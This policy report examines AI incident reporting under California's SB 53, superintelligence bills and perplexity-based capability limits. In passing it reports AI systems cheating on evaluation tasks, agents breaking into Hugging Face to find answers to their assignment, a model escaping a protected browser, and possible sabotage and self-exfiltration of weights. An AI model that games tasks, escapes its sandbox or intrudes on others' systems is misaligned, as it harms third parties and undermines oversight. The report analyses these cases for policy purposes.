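A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to cover every security breach at an AI company. One practical reason for a limit is that AI models often misbehave in tests. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If a developer ran 10,000 test tasks a day and its models tried to cheat on 1 per cent of them, a duty to report every attempt would produce 36,500 reports a year. Officials could easily miss the few that mattered. Ziosi and colleagues say that how incident information is sorted is one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

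Broad reporting requirements can also discourage companies from looking for problems, because a company that monitors its models closely will find more incidents to report than one that doesn't. And filing urgent reports may take staff away from containing an accident.

Confidentiality is another concern, since a detailed account of how a model defeated a security system could help attackers and competitors. SB 53 already exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, and officials must strongly consider trade secrets and security before sharing the reports with other parts of government. The public will see only combined, anonymous information in an annual report, which the state must produce starting in January 2027.

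*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank AEI, defends the three state laws more generally. It argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. This is a good reason to require information before requiring specific safeguards, but it doesn't support a narrow definition of an incident, which reduces the information the state receives.

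The practical objections are strongest when companies must file long, urgent reports on every odd test result. Arnold and Llerena would keep the narrow categories for more burdensome disclosures and use wider ones for disclosures that require little. A company could send a simple notice during an emergency and a fuller account afterwards. It could report less urgent events periodically, and the law could let it combine them and remove identifying details.

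### Proposals to widen reporting

Arnold and Llerena want model theft and loss of control to be reportable even if nobody is harmed. They also suggest covering events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced biological or hacking abilities, or that show a failure of safety or security measures. The Hugging Face breach would easily qualify, without anyone having to settle whether the models had been deceptive. "Unexpected" would need a tighter definition, though, because the developer knows best what it expected and could claim to have foreseen almost anything.

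OpenAI proposed a narrower trigger when it asked California to strengthen SB 53 in August. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company asked for monitoring of conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This trigger requires no injury and fits the breach. But it is based so closely on the breach that it would not cover a model that sabotaged its developer's own safety research, because no third party would be involved.

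The EU's Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to report some incidents even if no one is injured. Signatories must report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models within five days of learning of them. These breaches include the theft of model weights and a model copying its own weights out of the company.

Reporting on unreleased models needs more than a wider list of reportable accidents. Staff sometimes use these models with fewer safeguards than the public versions have. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of their internal risk assessments, but the summaries may reveal little because the law sets no minimum standard for the assessments. Arnold and Llerena warn that if companies have to report only what their assessments find, they have an incentive to assess less carefully, or not at all. They recommend setting minimum requirements and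 giving officials the power to investigate when a report leaves important questions unanswered.

They also want an agency to have limited power to revise the reporting rules, because events that are surprising now may become routine while new ones appear. The reporting section of SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services very little of that power. The office can let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead if it is at least substantially equivalent, but it can't add a category of incident. A legislature worried about an agency weakening the rules could let the agency add categories freely but require a new law to remove one.

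California's November recommendations take up some of these ideas. Besides the wider incident reporting that the governor announced, they would cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to the news site CalMatters. The shorter deadline will help only if the state also changes the definition of a critical safety incident or counts the time from when a company first learns of the event. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work quickly with the legislature to put "full incident reporting" into law.

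At an October hearing on SB 53, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said legislators would introduce a comprehensive package of bills when they returned (Leathley (2026), in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*). On 7 December, the day the new session opened, Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, reported on the Assure Act, which would extend the state's AI rules to more companies and to model development. The legislature does not appear to have amended the incident definition so far. If it does, New York and Illinois will keep the old wording until their own legislatures act, because they copied California's definition instead of citing it.

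## Proposed legal limits on superintelligence and on measured capability

State AI laws mostly require companies to publish documents and report accidents. Several proposals from late 2026 would limit how capable an AI system may become, or how much it may help build its successor. None is law, and people still disagree about what their main terms should mean.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

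Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled the bill on 23 September. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Advanced systems would then need federal approval. Some violations could lead to 20 years in prison.

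*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, gives two ways a system could count as superintelligent. It could be a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" over "a broad range of domains or tasks", or one that could "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". The sponsors issued this summary before the bill's text was public. Cappelletti, whose news agency received the bill first, describes a system that "exceeds" human ability, which would exclude one that only matches it.

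The bill also covers systems that fall short of superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), it uses the term "superintelligence precursor characteristic" for any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, and gives a list of six. The bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displayed even one of them. One is an ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and another concerns getting around restrictions to hack into computers.

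### Would the bill ban today's models?

Reason argues that the bill would outlaw models that leading companies have already built. A likely example is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on the day the sponsors announced the bill. Astra escaped from a well-protected browser in OpenAI's own trials, so it very probably has the hacking trait. The ban covers development and possession as well as deployment, so the unfiltered model on OpenAI's own computers would be illegal even if the public version has filters and refuses most requests for help with cyberattacks.

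Whether a model has the research trait would depend on how a court read "automate". If the word meant doing all of the research without people, a model that writes and debugs code for human researchers would not qualify. "Greatly accelerate" is easier to satisfy. Reason cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had recently been improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up came from using AI in research. If AI lets a company make a year's progress in little more than six months, it would be hard to argue that the acceleration isn't great.

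It is less clear whether Astra meets the definition of superintelligence itself. The summary doesn't specify which people to compare a system with, how many tasks make a broad range or how reliable the system must be. Astra would probably qualify if it were compared with the median adult on written tasks, but it might not if it were compared with specialists in each field or had to give the right answer every time. Either way, the bill's threshold is far below the one in the Levels of AGI, where superintelligence means outperforming all humans.

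Reason is therefore largely right about the precursor traits, though its headline charge is harder to prove for the main definition. The breadth is more serious because the penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. For example, a student might download an open model to a home computer and ignore published evidence that it can break into protected networks. The student would possess the model and may have been reckless about what it can do.

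The sponsors don't appear to have answered Reason directly, but their earlier statements suggest they would accept much of its criticism. When they announced the bill, they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and presented this as a reason to act. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes the aim as preventing companies "from building machines humans cannot control". If current models already show the dangerous traits, a law that exempted them would not address the sponsors' concern.

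That answer justifies a pause better than it justifies the bill's structure. The pause is supposed to end when the new department has its rules and can approve systems. But if Astra has a forbidden trait, it is unclear what the department could approve, unless its approval overrides the ban on precursors. The pause on advanced AI could then become a permanent ban on models that people already use.

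Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long called for AI regulation, thinks a permanent ban imposed by one country goes too far. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he supports a federal AI agency and is open to a pause of several years. The sponsors would have the United States seek international agreements against superintelligence, but their ban wouldn't depend on other countries signing.

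Casar has since proposed a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI. In November he told the podcast *Machine Gods* that the bill should be a priority for the next Congress and might attract Republicans. When asked how it would work, he pointed to the broader bill. But Reason found that the broader bill mentions "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it, so the skinny bill would still need a definition.

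### Earlier federal definitions

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had used the term "artificial superintelligence" a year earlier in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, which also has not become law. Legisletter's *S. 2938* explains that the bill's definition requires an ability to operate autonomously for long periods, which the definition in the Sanders summary does not. A model that answered any question better than an expert, but stopped after each answer, could be superintelligent under the summary but not under the earlier bill.

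The 2025 bill would require developers of advanced systems to take part in a federal testing programme before deploying them, and would fine those that didn't at least $1 million a day. According to the text on congress.wiki, one of the programme's tasks would be to help Congress determine whether AI systems could reach superintelligence. A loose definition does less damage in this bill because officials would use it to decide what to study. If they misjudged a borderline model, they could correct their report, whereas the same mistake under the 2026 bill could send someone to prison.

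A third bill, S. 2604 of July 2025, uses another name for almost the same level of ability. According to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, it defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks. The bill would set up a committee to prepare for AGI's effects on national defence. If Congress passed both this bill and the Sanders–Casar one, the Pentagon would be planning for a technology that another statute banned under a different name.

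### How perplexity works

OpenAI has proposed a numerical limit. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, argued on 22 November that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use that measure to inform shared safety standards. Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, also of OpenAI, called for laboratories to agree on limits to superintelligence, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

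Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and an evaluator looks at the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss for that token is minus the natural logarithm of this probability. The evaluator averages the losses over a test text and calculates:

perplexity = e^(average loss)

Suppose a model gives the correct tokens in a three-token text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The losses, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms), are about 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. Their average is about 1.39, which gives a perplexity of 4, the same uncertainty as choosing among four equally likely tokens. An average loss of 1.5 nats gives a perplexity of about 4.5, and 1.4 nats gives about 4.1. A lower loss means better prediction, so a limit on capability would set a minimum loss.

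overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main losses that Pachocki disclosed, all measured before any reinforcement learning. The perplexities here follow from the formula.

| Model or stage | Average loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 |

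Pachocki proposes that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and that they not cross a limit until they reach a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. For example, a limit of 0.70 might apply until a laboratory could show that its monitors detected a specified share of planted sabotage attempts. The laboratories would set both figures.

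### The case for using it

Perplexity fixes one of the main faults of a compute threshold. If engineers find a way to train an equally good model with a quarter of the compute, the model can fall below a compute threshold, but its perplexity stays about the same. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR researcher who thinks perplexity is much better than compute alone for this reason, as efficiency gains appear to be a very large part of the recent acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, called it "a natural metric to track and create limits around".

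Loss is also easy to measure, and developers can do so while a model is still training and stop if it approaches a limit. Engineers can often forecast the final loss before a large run starts. OpenAI has used the measure privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), so it has several generations of models to compare.

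A cap might slow progress considerably even if it missed many improvements. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimated how fast open-weight reasoning models became more capable when the perplexity of the underlying model stayed the same. Their scores on a general capability index rose 52 per cent as fast as the best open-weight scores (plausible range 35 to 75 per cent). If this result carried over to the leading companies, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that the result would carry over, especially if a cap left companies with no other way to improve.

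### What happens when a limit depends on the number

A laboratory that uses loss only to guide its research has good reason to measure it accurately, because a misleading test could lead it to spend millions of dollars on a training method that doesn't work. Once the law requires it to stop when loss gets too low, the laboratory also has a reason to prefer a test on which its best model looks slightly worse. It will look for ways to improve its models without lowering the loss, and the more it finds, the less accurately loss measures what its models can do. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law.

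A change of vocabulary, for example, can make a model appear much weaker even when it predicts text equally well. Suppose a model's total loss on a file of code is 1,000 nats, and its vocabulary splits the file into 1,000 tokens. The average loss is 1.0 nats per token. If the laboratory switches to a vocabulary with longer tokens that splits the file into 800, and the model predicts the whole file exactly as well as before, the average rises to 1.25.

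Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes in the file would prevent this trick, but it wouldn't settle which file to use. The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI tests its models on internal code that it keeps out of training. Outsiders can't repeat a test on code they haven't seen. They could repeat a test on a shared public file, but developers could train on that file, deliberately or by accident. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. He also notes that the philosopher Toby Ord fears the shape of OpenAI's published curve may be a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz himself doubts it.

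Even when measured honestly, perplexity can rank a less accurate model above a more accurate one. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that this can happen because perplexity also depends on confidence. On a ten-token test, one model might get nine tokens right, giving each a probability of 0.9, but give the correct tenth token only 0.001, for a perplexity of about 2.2. A more cautious model might get eight right at 0.8 and give the other two correct tokens 0.15 each, for a perplexity of about 1.7. A law barring models with a perplexity below 2 would stop the second model and allow the more accurate one. Differences this stark are unlikely between large models tested on millions of tokens, but under a legal limit even a small difference could decide whether a model is allowed.

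### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, answered Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss "an excellent research tool", but argued that it had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It can be gamed, and it leaves out everything a model learns in reinforcement learning.

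A limit on loss can miss large gains in capability made after pretraining, the first long stage of training on text. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but GPT-4o scores 127 on the capability index in Kaplan's post and o1 scores 142.5. After pretraining, OpenAI trained o1 to reason at length before answering. A 2023 agreement among laboratories not to go below a loss of 0.90 would have allowed both models. Mowshowitz draws the same conclusion from OpenAI's graph, on which GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, have nearly the same score.

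Other evidence fits this. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capability index grew almost twice as fast over a two-year period as over the two years before it, and that the acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning. The timing doesn't prove that these caused the acceleration, but they are the most likely cause, and it would be odd for a limit on AI capability to ignore them.

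Kaplan's most important objection is that companies unable to improve pretraining would put more computing into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks "may be a more dangerous path". This is plausible, because a model trained this way may learn to get high scores by means its developer didn't want. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for answers to their assignment. A cap that led to more systems like these could make AI less safe even while the official number stayed steady.

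Perplexity could still be one measure among several. Pachocki's proposal already allows for "other measurements", and a second limit on the computing used for reinforcement learning would close part of the gap. Kaplan wants to work on shared measures, so the two companies may disagree less about whether to use perplexity than about how much to rely on it. The harder problem is that no one predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI knows that its models began to produce major mathematical results at about 0.76 because it trained one and saw what it could do, but it has no comparable evidence for 0.70.

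### Limiting the activity

Other proposals restrict what developers do with a model rather than how capable it can be. The recommendations that California's Government Operations Agency published in November include a power to cap AI systems that design their own successors. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a federal law requiring developers to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic is itself trying a 14-day wait.

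Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 March and the waiting period is 75 days. Its staff could test the model and let customers use it, but couldn't use it for research on its successor until 15 May. Evaluators could use that time to look for hidden faults before the model could pass them on. An inspector could check the dates against access records.

A waiting period still needs a definition of "much stronger", and therefore a way to measure capability. A developer that updated its model every two weeks might never make a single change large enough to trigger the wait, though the model could become far more capable over a year. Comparing each update with the last model that had completed a wait would prevent this. "Help" is also vague, since it could mean fixing one error in the training code or running 500 experiments overnight.

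California's cap would need to limit something measurable. It could restrict the share of a developer's research computing that AI agents control, or the number of generations a system may produce without a full human review. Human approval alone would be a weak test, because an engineer who accepts all 200 changes that agents propose to a training program in one afternoon has technically supervised the work. California faced the same difficulty with the drivers of Level 2 cars.

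An advantage of limiting activities rather than capability levels is that a hospital could keep using a very capable model. The model's developer would break the law only by using it to develop a successor. Activity limits are weaker against dangers that don't involve AI research. A model kept away from its developer's training code could still break into a company's network.

### Who would measure and who could revise

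| Proposal | Who would measure | Who could revise the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Probably the new department, and a court in a criminal case | Congress |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | A federal testing programme, with outside assessors where feasible | Congress |
| OpenAI's perplexity limits | Each laboratory, on its own private code | The laboratories that adopt them |
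| California's cap on self-improvement | Undecided, though the state wants independent testers | The legislature, or an agency it authorises |
| Amodei's waiting period | The developer, checked by evaluators inside the company | Congress, or a regulator it authorises |

Outsiders have the least control over perplexity. Kaplan points out that each laboratory measures loss on its own code, so 0.75 at Anthropic and 0.75 at OpenAI aren't equivalent. The Rupture Brief notes that neither of the OpenAI essays provides for outside checks, whereas Kaplan's post suggests placing evaluators inside the laboratories. An evaluator with access to the private code could at least confirm that a company had not changed its test or its vocabulary since the last model.

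Both federal bills, by contrast, would put public officials in charge of the testing, but only Congress could correct a flawed definition, unless it delegated the job. Congress has little time to pass either bill as written, because unpassed bills expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. If theirs expires, Casar and Sanders would have to reintroduce it, and could then define recursive self-improvement and narrow the list of traits.

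A perplexity limit could become binding sooner, without a new law. Altman has linked the measure to a White House accord in which laboratories agreed to develop safety standards. If OpenAI also wrote a limit of 0.70 into its frontier AI framework under SB 53, California could fine it for training a model past that limit. OpenAI could then lower the limit to 0.65, as long as it published the change and its reasons within 30 days.
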